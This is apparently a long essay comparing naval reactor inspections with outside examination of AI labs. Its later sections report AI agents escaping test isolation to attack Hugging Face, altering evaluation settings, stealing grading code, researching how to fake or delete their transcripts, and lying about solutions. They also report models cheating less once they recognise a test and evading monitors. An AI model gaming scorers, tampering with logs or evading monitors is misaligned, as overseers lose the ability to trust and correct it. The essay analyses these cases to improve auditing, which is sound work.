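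The arrangement has outlasted its founder. By 2003 Naval Reactors had its fourth director, and captains were still sending him their quarterly letters. A director who serves eight years can also wait longer for a reluctant site to fix something than an official who leaves after two. The Navy is now reorganising the command that Naval Reactors belongs to within the Navy, and the Naval Reactors Historical Association notes that the effect on the office is not yet public. The director's powers should survive the reorganisation because they are set by statute.

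Beckett began his testimony by warning that the programme's lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. One reason to take the warning seriously is that he was speaking to a friendly audience and could easily have left it out. Former members of the programme had served on the safety board and its staff, and the board's vice chairman had worked for the programme as a contractor for 12 years. Another organisation would also find it hard to develop similar auditors quickly, because Naval Reactors recruits most of its headquarters engineers straight from college and trains them in its own way of working.

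## Do the examinations find bad practice, and do they prevent it?

By the end of 2024, US naval reactors had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says its ships have safely travelled 177 million miles on nuclear power, and the Navy has never reported a reactor accident on any of them. Outside examiners have checked the crews for most of that time. Their examinations may have contributed to this record, but the record alone doesn't show how much.

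The examinations may deserve some credit for the programme's success, but the record cannot show how much, because the office that sets the standards for them also designs the reactors and selects and trains the crews. The programme attributes its success to strong central leadership, thorough training, conservative design and operation, and an insistence on excellence. It does not list examinations, although they could come under several of those headings. Naval Reactors officials also warned NASA against looking for a "silver bullet" among their methods.

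The reactors' design makes it harder to tell how much the crews contribute to safety. The reactors are small and fairly simple, and they stay stable when the demand for power changes, without immediate action by an operator. Crews can therefore make some mistakes without causing an accident, and even a mediocre crew might never have one.

To isolate the effect of the examinations, a researcher would need similar crews on similar ships that nobody examined, and no such group exists. Civilian power stations are a poor substitute because they have larger reactors, different owners and differently trained staff. Comparing the periods before and after fleet officers took over the examinations from headquarters would not help much either, because the fleet was growing quickly at the time.

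The clean record is also limited as statistical evidence. If accidents happened at random, on average once every 2,500 reactor-years, a fleet would still have about a 5% chance of completing 7,600 reactor-years without one. The record therefore makes higher accident rates unlikely, but with 97 reactors in service, even one accident every 2,500 reactor-years would mean one about every 26 years.

The effect of the examinations could easily be too small to show up in such a record. Suppose they halved the accident rate, from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 20,000. The chance of a clean record would rise from 47% to 68%, so the Navy could plausibly have had the same record with or without them. (The rates are invented, but any rare accident raises the same difficulty.) Checking whether inspectors find existing faults is more informative.

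### The General Accounting Office's review

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, carried out the most thorough outside review on the public record. In August 1989, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked it to look into allegations about the laboratories that design the Navy's reactors, including excessive radiation doses, unsafe reactor designs and mishandled asbestos and waste. Few outsiders had ever checked the laboratories, because the law exempts Naval Reactors from review by the independent bodies that oversee other nuclear sites.

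According to NASA, the GAO team spent 14 months on the review and had unrestricted access to people, sites and records. The team wrote to more than 4,000 workers at one laboratory and its subcontractors, asking for information and offering to meet outside working hours (GAO, 1991). It took 57 air samples, all of which tested negative for asbestos. It also examined more than 1,700 incident reports from the land-based reactors where the Navy trains operators. None described an accident that had damaged reactor fuel, and many of the incidents were as minor as a blown fuse or a loose wire.

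GAO found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions and made no recommendations. It told Congress that it had found "no significant deficiencies", though the team did find some exposed asbestos, a few wrongly classified documents and contamination from waste that the laboratories had buried decades earlier.

GAO also counted 919 formal audits by Naval Reactors' field offices from January 1988 to December 1990, more than one per working day. Headquarters carried out another 28 in nearly the same period. Nine of these were safeguards examinations of the training reactors, by teams of four to six senior people. Each training reactor was examined this way every two years.

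At a site in Idaho, the team asked for a list of every radiological deficiency on record for one month of 1989. There were 199, virtually all minor, and according to the list the site had corrected every one.

The review is good evidence about the laboratories and training reactors around 1990. GAO was independent and took some measurements of its own, which revealed little that the Navy's inspectors had missed. But the team did not go aboard ships or try to find out how many faults the safeguards examinations missed. Its favourable conclusion therefore applies more to the system of audits ashore than to the examination of crews at sea.

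### When many small findings are a good sign

GAO took a list of 199 deficiencies at one site in one month as a sign of thorough inspection. The officials who ran the sites said they deliberately pursued minor faults to avoid major ones.

The number of faults on a list depends on how many exist and what share of them inspectors notice and write down. If inspectors record 190 of 200 faults at one site and 50 of 1,000 at another, the second site looks better by the length of its list, even though it has five times as many faults.

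Naval Reactors teaches its people to picture problems as a triangle, with many small deficiencies at the base, fewer near misses above them and serious incidents at the top. Its reasoning is that an organisation that keeps correcting small deficiencies will have fewer serious incidents. NASA describes a course for future commanding officers in which one instructor lectures on megacuries of radioactivity and the next on picocuries, a unit a billion billion times smaller. The second lecture is about how quickly small problems can become unmanageable.

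That reasoning is sound where large and small faults share a cause. A technician who skips small steps when nobody is looking may one day skip an important one. But a flaw in a reactor's design has little to do with whether somebody labelled a waste drum, so finding unlabelled drums may not help an inspector find the flaw.

A long list is also a bad sign if the same faults recur, because the site is then correcting individual mistakes without fixing their causes. Inspectors under pressure to show results can fill a report with findings about missing signatures, which are easy to find, and never check whether the operators understand the plant.

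Comparing the outside examiners' list of faults with the site's own is more useful than counting the entries on either. Suppose the examiners find 50 faults and 40 of them are already on the site's list. If the examiners searched independently, the site is probably catching about 80% of faults of that kind. If only five are on its list, it is probably catching about 10%, however long the list is. Naval Reactors makes the same comparison when it grades self-assessments, though as far as outsiders know, it doesn't calculate a percentage.

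None of this works well against forgery. A carefully forged log has no gaps and can make a ship look better than an honest log with a few missed tests.

### USS Hampton

The attack submarine USS Hampton arrived in San Diego on 17 September 2007 after seven months at sea. Technicians aboard had skipped tests of the reactor's cooling water for at least a month, then filled in the logs as if they had done them. A source told the Navy Times that their division officer knew, according to a report quoted by the blogger edschweppe.

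A chief petty officer from the submarine's squadron, the command immediately above the ship, discovered the forgery. Vice Admiral John Donnelly, who commanded the submarine force, said the chief had come aboard for a routine inspection, noticed irregularities in the records and started to follow them up. Fuentes (2007), in *Submarine Hampton under investigation*, reported that the problems emerged while the ship and the squadron were preparing for the end-of-deployment examination. The Navy Times identified this examination as the ORSE.

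So the squadron found it, not the NPEB or Naval Reactors' headquarters. The Herald's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks* placed the inspection near the end of the deployment, while other accounts don't make clear whether it happened just before or just after the ship reached port.

The squadron commander ordered an investigation and kept the submarine in port. By mid-October, the Navy had punished one officer and five enlisted sailors. On 25 October, Commander Michael Portland lost command of the submarine. The Navy eventually punished four officers and seven enlisted sailors in total, and the squadron commander also dismissed the engineer officer. A Navy spokesman said the crew and the public had never been in danger, and presented the discovery as an example of redundant checks working.

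The falsification began earlier than it first appeared. According to Fox News, the Navy's final report, released in March 2008, traced it back to November 2006, about ten months before it was discovered. Fox News described the tests as weekly, but earlier reports described them as daily, so the period may have included about 43 tests or about 300. The number of results the technicians invented is not public.

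The investigators also found dozens of other breaches of integrity. *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a blog post by a former submarine engineer officer, quotes newspaper coverage in which an officer alleged that he and others had falsified test scores or received answers in advance. In the Hampton's defence, the blogger thought that some of the lesser charges were "piling on", and that an investigator could find similar things on very good submarines. This suggests that the problems were not limited to the Hampton.

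The date of the Hampton's previous ORSE does not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether one took place during those ten months and missed the forgery. If examinations came 12 to 15 months apart and the next was due in September or October 2007, the previous one fell between June and October 2006, just before the earliest known falsification. The NPEB therefore probably had no chance to catch it. This estimate assumes that the Navy kept to its schedule, which it did not always do to the month, and that investigators found the first false entry.

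Others had chances to catch the falsification. The captain and the engineer officer were aboard throughout. Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded the Pacific submarines, criticised Portland for failing to identify the problems for more than a year. The submarine had just moved to San Diego from Norfolk, Virginia, so it had presumably belonged to a different squadron when the falsification began, and the chief who noticed the irregularities may have been looking at these logs for the first time.

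The approaching ORSE partly led to the discovery, because the preparations brought someone from outside the ship to read the logs. But it did not deter the technicians from forging them. They knew that examiners would eventually read those records, and this may even have been one of their reasons for the forgery, since blank entries would have been much easier to spot.

### The answer key at Charleston

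The cheating at the Navy's training unit in Charleston went on for at least seven years before anyone in authority knew. It involved experienced instructors on one of the unit's two moored training ships, converted submarines with working reactors. The instructors had to pass a written examination to qualify as engineering watch supervisors, and many had the answers beforehand.

*34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) describes how the sailors cheated. Sometime between 2004 and 2006, a file of past examinations and answer keys left the Navy's controlled system. Sailors called it the "Pencil File" and shared it by personal email and other electronic means. It remained useful because the Navy hardly changed the examination between 2004 and 2014.

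The Navy first estimated that 20 to 30 sailors had taken part. After more than 950 interviews, investigators had implicated 78 and cleared 32 of them. The Navy expelled 34 and suspended the punishment of two others whose involvement was minor. It referred the ten most serious cases for criminal investigation.

A sailor exposed the scheme in February 2014. Garamone reported that, according to the director of Naval Reactors, someone had offered the sailor a chance to cheat, and the sailor recognised this was wrong and reported it. The investigators, however, said that the sailor hesitated at first because the cheating seemed so widespread, and came forward for fear of being caught after news broke that Air Force officers had cheated on tests about nuclear missiles. At least 92 people were implicated in the Air Force case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

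Others had known about the scheme and kept quiet. The investigators established that 32 people on the ship knew about it, and seven of them said they had feared repercussions if they reported it.

The investigators concluded that the Navy could not rely only on secure examination papers and personal integrity. It also had to reduce people's motivation to cheat, change the questions and make the examinations less predictable. A Navy spokesman said the Navy had tightened the security of the examination. That would make another collection like the Pencil File harder to assemble, but it would not reduce the motivation to cheat.

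This case reflects worse on outside examiners than the Hampton's does. If headquarters kept to its schedule of evaluating training sites every two years, its teams visited Charleston at least three times while the file was circulating, and they apparently did not find it. The spokesman said the scheme was very difficult to detect because the sailors kept it to themselves and used private channels.

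That is a fair excuse for not finding the file. But examiners could have compared two old papers, seen that the unit was setting nearly the same examination year after year, and reported that the test was easy to compromise. They did not need to read anyone's email or suspect any particular person to do this. There is no public account of whether a visiting team ever made that comparison.

### Rehearsal, forgery and the Navy's reply

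Some former submarine officers object more broadly that constant inspection teaches sailors to perform for inspectors and to produce perfect paperwork, whether or not the work behind it is any good.

Much of their argument came out after another scandal, on the submarine USS Memphis. In November 2010, the Navy discovered that sailors there were receiving answers by email before qualification tests, taking tests without supervision and openly asking officers for the answer keys. It removed the captain and about a tenth of the crew. Quinn (2011), in *Cheating Rampant in Navy's Submarine Crews*, quoted a former instructor at the Navy's submarine school who had heard about cheating from members of a dozen other crews. The instructor said that the Navy had demanded more and more paperwork until its expectations no longer matched what crews did. Tests in the nuclear department had also become so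 hard that they had little to do with daily work.

The charge that crews rehearse for the examination is partly right, as the scripted drills on the junior officer's submarine suggest. But the same officer reported that ships did nearly as well on surprise ORSEs, which counts against the idea that crews learn only how to perform for examiners.

Examiners can also make it harder for crews to rehearse. GAO found that field staff at one group of training reactors made unannounced visits and, once a quarter, also watched each reactor for 36 hours without a break. A crew can stay on its best behaviour more easily for a half-hour interview than for 36 hours, which covers several shifts and many quiet periods. Observation this long is harder to arrange on a submarine at sea because every visitor needs a bunk.

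Forgery is a more serious problem. Donnelly thought the Hampton's sailors had pushed the "easy button" to avoid long hours and hard work. The same former engineer officer, in *USS Hampton* (2007), wanted the Navy to ask why a whole division had decided to avoid this particular requirement. He suggested that sailors might be able to do the tests less often or in less time, and that supervisors should spend more time watching the work and less on paperwork.

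The two explanations are compatible. A technician who misses a test is certain to be in trouble if he admits it, but if he forges the result he is in trouble only if somebody notices. A captain who humiliates people for their mistakes gives them more reason to hide them. Walsh's criticism of Portland fits this, since he wrote that the captain set unachievable standards, would not tolerate failure and berated people in public.

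The examinations are only one source of that pressure. A ship would need a log of its water chemistry even without examiners, and the Charleston instructors would still have needed to qualify. Without examinations, sailors would have less reason to forge a log, but they would also have less reason to do the tests, and one fewer outsider would read the results. The objection is a stronger argument against harsh captains and badly designed paperwork than against examiners.

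The Navy has replied that such cases are rare and that it punishes them severely. Donnelly said in 2007 that he had no sign of a problem across the submarine force, at least not on the Hampton's scale. After a sailor from the Memphis complained that cheating was pervasive, the inspector general for the Atlantic submarine force investigated, and the force's commander declared the claims unsubstantiated in December 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* reported that investigators had never contacted Christopher Brownfield, a former submarine officer whose book described cheating on another boat.

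Admiral Kirkland Donald, then director of Naval Reactors, was less confident in private. In September 2010, shortly before the Memphis case came to light, he wrote to the head of the Navy that he wished he could say the problem was solved, but that occasional cases showed it was not. The Pencil File was already circulating in Charleston by then, and it was still circulating 15 months later, when the Atlantic submarine force dismissed the sailor's complaint. The complaint was about submarines rather than the training unit, so the dismissal may have been correct. But the Navy was not in a good position to know how much cheating was taking place.

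Nobody outside the Navy knows whether the examinations find bad practice or prevent it. A squadron inspector and a sailor who spoke up exposed the cases above, and public accounts of the Memphis case do not credit the examining board with the discovery. There is no public case of the board catching a forger, but its reports are secret, so it may have caught some without making the news.

The Navy could answer some of these questions with records it already has. It could compare the grades from surprise and scheduled examinations, or check whether ships with poor grades later had more incidents than ships with good ones. It does not appear to have published either comparison.

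## What can a lab's conduct show that tests of its models cannot?

AI labs have had enough mishaps since 2025 to test the naval idea on. For each one, an outsider can ask whether a model evaluation could have exposed the fault, and whether an examiner would plausibly have found it by reading records, running drills or interviewing staff. Hindsight makes the faults seem easier for an examiner to find than they would have been, because everyone now knows where to look. The cases are also a skewed sample, since many became public only because a lab chose to describe them.

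### Weights

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in outside software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), a Peruvian news story that draws on The Washington Post. Anthropic replied that the agents had not reached users' conversations, source code or weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty scheme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

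No test of Anthropic's models could have revealed this, because the weakness was in purchased software. An examiner could have asked which outside applications were connected to the company's systems, who had approved each one, and when anyone had last checked it. But an ordinary security auditor would ask the same questions, so the case is only modest support for a new kind of examination.

Cathedral's intrusion tested Anthropic's security somewhat as a drill would, though Anthropic had not asked for it. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the agents' access the same day. An examiner would want to know how long the security staff took to act on the first alert and which part of the activity they missed.

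In the other case, OpenAI found a recording device behind the television in one of its conference rooms on 30 September 2026, and the FBI later arrested one of the company's engineers. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), camera footage placed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint against him does not explain what he wanted to do with any recordings.

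A model evaluation would not have helped here either. An examiner might have noticed that a room used for sensitive conversations had no camera, or asked employees what they do when they see a colleague somewhere he shouldn't be. But a yearly examination would almost certainly have missed the device. OpenAI said the engineer had planted it only a few days before the company found it, which is a respectable result for its own security staff.

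Neither incident is publicly known to have reached model weights. The incidents show that outsiders and insiders try to get at the labs' secrets, and that the labs' ordinary business security has gaps. Any conclusion about weights would rest on the assumption that a lab guards them about as well as its sales software. A lab might sensibly guard them much better, so an examiner would have to inspect the controls on the weights themselves.

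### Training runs and evaluations

The evidence about runs is much stronger, and most of it comes from 2026.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, used only internally, could break into computer systems. The company ran many copies of the models as agents, isolated them from the internet, and switched off certain safeguards so that the scores would reflect what the models could do. The agents escaped this isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

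METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI to study what had happened, with a third from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

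The trouble extended beyond Hugging Face to OpenAI's own research computers. In an account quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on those computers. The agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI was running a model evaluation at the time, and it showed that these models would attack a stranger's computers to improve a score. The evaluation could not show how the lab had handled earlier warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced unexpected communication between agents back to May, and an outage that agents had caused in a shared software store to early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the message board was wiped and then rebuilt before the attack.

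An unexplained outage is comparable to the uncleared alarm that a naval crew must report to its captain, and an examiner would look for it in the records. If staff at OpenAI noticed the messages in May and thought them harmless, their notes from the time should give their reasons. If nobody noticed, the lack of notes would be a finding. An examiner would have needed luck to read those notes before July, because there were only about two months to do it.

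One weakness that did not depend on timing was that OpenAI had not connected the guardrails it uses on its commercial services to the system where a highly capable model was running with safeguards off. OpenAI concluded that those guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. An examiner with no expertise in how models work could have found this gap by asking for a list of the company's monitors and the systems each one covered.

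The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their remit was the agents' behaviour. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own computers, and how the company investigated and planned its repairs. OpenAI's technical report did not fill the gap either. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the report contained essentially no reasoning from the company's employees. An examiner could get that reasoning by interviewing the people on duty about what they had seen, what they thought it meant, and whether they believed they were allowed to stop the evaluation.

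### Faults that labs found late

OpenAI has since published a list of incidents in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. By mid-October the list had 19 entries, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four most recently added all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

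In one of those four, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. Another AI model graded the responses and marked some correct and others incorrect.

Inconsistent grading does more damage in a training run than in a test, because training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer quoted by Forlini, thought there was reason to believe that OpenAI's agents had earned rewards for successful cheating. If so, training built the habit into the model's weights. A later evaluation might detect the habit, but it wouldn't show when the run went wrong or whether anyone had a chance to stop the run.

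Model evaluations also can't measure how quickly a lab's staff react. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI may have had a good reason to let it continue, such as collecting evidence, or the reviewer may have needed permission from someone who was asleep. Examiners could interview staff to find out which it was, and run a drill to measure whether the next delay would be shorter.

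After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which its model Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, according to McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post by the security company Sophos. The earliest dated from April 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for at least two months. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributed the incidents to test environments that people had set up wrongly.

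An examiner who sampled those records would probably have missed all three incidents. If each incident took up one run, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. An examiner would have done better to ask who was reading the transcripts and what would prompt them to look for a break-in. According to McKerchar, a rival's bad news prompted the search. A lab that had not yet searched would have had to admit it, and the examiner could have recorded that as a finding without locating any incidents.

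The labs have already fixed some of this. OpenAI said it had extended its misalignment monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. This implies that the monitoring previously covered only some of them. In September, the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from an announcement whether employees use the process, or what happens to those who do.

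### Releases

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI acknowledged that a model evaluation could have caught the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, the company explained that its launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. The tests it did run gave good results, as did a trial with a small number of users, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

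People at the lab already had the information, and an examiner who interviewed the testers that week would probably have heard it. More realistically, an examiner would have visited some months earlier and asked a general question, such as what the lab does when the numbers look good but an experienced tester is uneasy. At the time, the lab seems to have gone by the numbers. A lab is unlikely to put it that way in a written policy, so examiners would have to learn it from past launches. The staff apparently followed their launch process, but the process itself was faulty, and that is harder for an examiner to see than a skipped step.

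Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that answers users on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and violated company policy, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for such changes.

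Any evaluation of the model before that morning would have remained accurate, because the weights had not changed, but it would not have revealed the problem. A test of the live service would have caught the fault within hours, but the public caught it that quickly anyway. An examiner could have exposed the weakness beforehand with a drill, by asking an engineer to try to push a harmless, unapproved change into a copy of the system and seeing whether anything stopped it. xAI also had some warning. In February 2025, it had blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved change to Grok's instructions. A naval examiner who found the same deficiency twice in three months would conclude that the crew had dealt with the culprit without fixing the cause.

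Releases also go wrong when a model reaches the wrong people. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected users, but unauthorised users gained access with the help of information from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company that handles data for model developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the attackers who breached Mercor got in through an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, another company's software. An examiner at Anthropic could check how it grants access to contractors and whether it withdraws that access when a supplier has a breach. But an examination of the lab would not have reached the original fault, which was two companies away.

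### Models and people who recognise a test

A more general reason to want evidence from outside tests is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, or at least write in their reasoning that they may be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

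A suspicion like that does not always affect what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single test setting, and peralice called the results tentative.

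*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring improved the results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. The two studies may not conflict, since peralice's extra line roughly revealed what the test was about.

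A safety score can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model ordinarily behaves, depending partly on what the model infers about the test's purpose. Sailors also know when they are being examined, and a captain may script drills around what he thinks the board wants to see. For models, at least, Hsu and Arnesen have measured how behaviour differs between tests and ordinary work, and OpenAI is starting to track that difference.

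Drills and interviews at a lab, like those on a submarine, are weaker evidence because people know they are being examined. A model is in some respects easier to examine, because a tester can run the same situation a thousand times with small variations, which can't be done with a lab's night shift. The advantage of examining conduct lies in the records, which people and agents mostly produce before they know that an examiner will choose that week to review. Transcripts of a model's work for real users have the same advantage, so auditors of the model also have good reason to want the lab's records.

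Those records are only useful if they are complete and accurate. The technicians on the USS Hampton forged their water tests, and AI agents have also looked for ways to falsify records. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check the transcripts. Some of their prototypes worked. Rein noted that recent incidents had nevertheless left plenty of evidence in logs, and argued that labs should protect the systems that record agents' work as critical security equipment.

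The margin may be shrinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the paper behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. In the most weakly protected simulated environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its written reasoning.

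An examiner who reads a lab's logs has to establish who or what could have altered them. That requires checking permissions and backups, which a test of the model won't show.

### The case for testing the model instead

Many people in the field would reply that the hazard lies in the model. A dangerous model can do great damage even at a careful lab, they might argue, and a lab's carelessness is only a nuisance if its model is harmless. Few people can evaluate the most capable models well, and time spent on change records leaves them less time to find out what the models can do. The measurements are also far from good enough. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI and described the need as urgent.

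The events of July 2026 partly support this view. With a weaker model, the same gaps in OpenAI's monitoring would have led to nothing. Current assurances also tend to rest on models' limited capabilities. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic, METR agreed that the risk from the company's models was low mainly for this reason. If limited capability is the main safeguard, someone has to keep testing what the models can do.

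Contrary to the objection's premise, auditors cannot in practice assess a model apart from the lab, because an evaluation depends on the lab's conduct. Evaluators rely on the lab to give them the model it will release, to leave its filters on after the test, and to keep unaltered transcripts. Spending a day checking these things can protect the value of many days of testing.

Testing a dangerous model is itself hazardous. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during evaluations, and so did one at AISI, whose job is to test models. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk tests and resumed them only after it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered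 how it designed the tests. More evaluation of more capable models means more of these hazardous operations, so anyone who argues for putting effort into testing has reason to support checks on how people run the tests.

Examining a lab's conduct and testing its models do not always need the same experts. Someone with a background in security or industrial safety could check access lists and time a response to an alarm. But only a person who understands the training can grade a training run, because they have to tell a harmless anomaly from a serious one. Naval Reactors took the same view of auditors who did not know the technical work. The objection therefore holds for grading training runs, which requires the same few people who are needed to test models.

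An examination of a lab's conduct can also miss faults that good conduct does not prevent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a previously unknown software flaw, which no examiner would have found in the company's records. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they had the tools a real attacker would have, and an examiner who compared the set-up with the plan would have found that they matched.

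A model's misbehavior is hardest to find by examining conduct when everyone at the lab is doing their job. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 through a set of tests for cheating, the rate was close to zero on almost all of them. An automated grader flagged a few runs, and after skimming them peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. A closer reading showed that the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to have used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. An examiner of conduct would have seen a working grader and a person who followed up on its flags, but finding the lie required comparing what the model had written with what it had done.

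## How much of a lab's operating practice do outside auditors inspect now?

Outside auditors inspect very little of a lab's operating practice directly. In late 2026, most outsiders who assess an AI lab either test its models or read what the lab has written about itself. A few, notably from METR, have also interviewed staff or used internal systems at the largest labs. Their published work mostly concerns how dangerous the models are or how fast the labs are improving them. They have given much less attention to whether staff follow the lab's own procedures.

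An outsider with access only to the model learns how it behaves in a test. One who can read the lab's policies and risk reports can check whether a rule exists and whether two documents contradict each other. Comparing the rule with what people do requires access to the work itself, through logs, interviews or time spent watching. (A log is a document too, but it is a trace of the work, whereas a risk report is somebody's later description of it.)

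### A scale for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the state of outside assessments in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. They tested what models could do and, increasingly, whether models tended to deceive people. Few looked at how a company managed risk or at its safety culture. Most assessments were one-time checks that nobody updated when the company changed its system.

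As a remedy, the paper proposes *frontier AI auditing*, in which an outsider verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, defined this way, did not yet exist.

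They want auditors to treat the whole company as the thing they are auditing, because an audit can be right about the part it examined and wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved flagship model and never sees a riskier one that staff use internally.
- The lab changes a filter or an instruction after the audit, like the engineer on night duty in the earlier invented example.
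- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The lab protects its public service well and leaves its training computers or stored weights exposed.

OpenAI had something like the last problem in July 2026, when its commercial guardrails did not cover the system its agents were running on.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine models and systems, computing hardware and how the lab uses it, and governance. Governance includes who approves a launch, how staff respond to an incident, and whether people in some part of the company habitually cut corners. Examining governance also helps an auditor judge everything else, since a document is more useful as evidence if the auditor knows who wrote it and what they stood to gain.

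The proposed timing is close to the Navy's. Auditors would assess governance and safety culture once or twice a year, about as often as the NPEB visits a ship. A training run or a release could trigger a separate review, as a reactor's first start-up does. Settings that change from day to day would need continuous automated monitoring, which has no real counterpart on a submarine at sea.

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more.

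| Level | Typical length | Evidence about how the lab works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Release checklists, decision records, past incidents, samples of training logs, interviews across several departments | $1 million or more |
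| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety; major decisions as staff make them | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Short-notice inspections of buildings and interviews with staff, by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors also get more access to the model at each level. At AAL-1, they query several versions through the lab's programming interface and can turn off some safety filters. At AAL-2 they see part of the model's internals, and at AAL-3 all of them. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs and hardware checks because it is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues compare the assurance they want at this level to that of an arms control treaty. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

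The difference between the first two levels matters most for examining a lab's conduct. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so they cannot detect a gap between the documentation and what people actually do. At AAL-2, they can detect such gaps in the areas they sample by interviewing staff about how decisions are made in practice and reproducing some of the lab's tests to check whether it ran them as described. They would still miss a problem outside those areas, or a determined effort to hide one.

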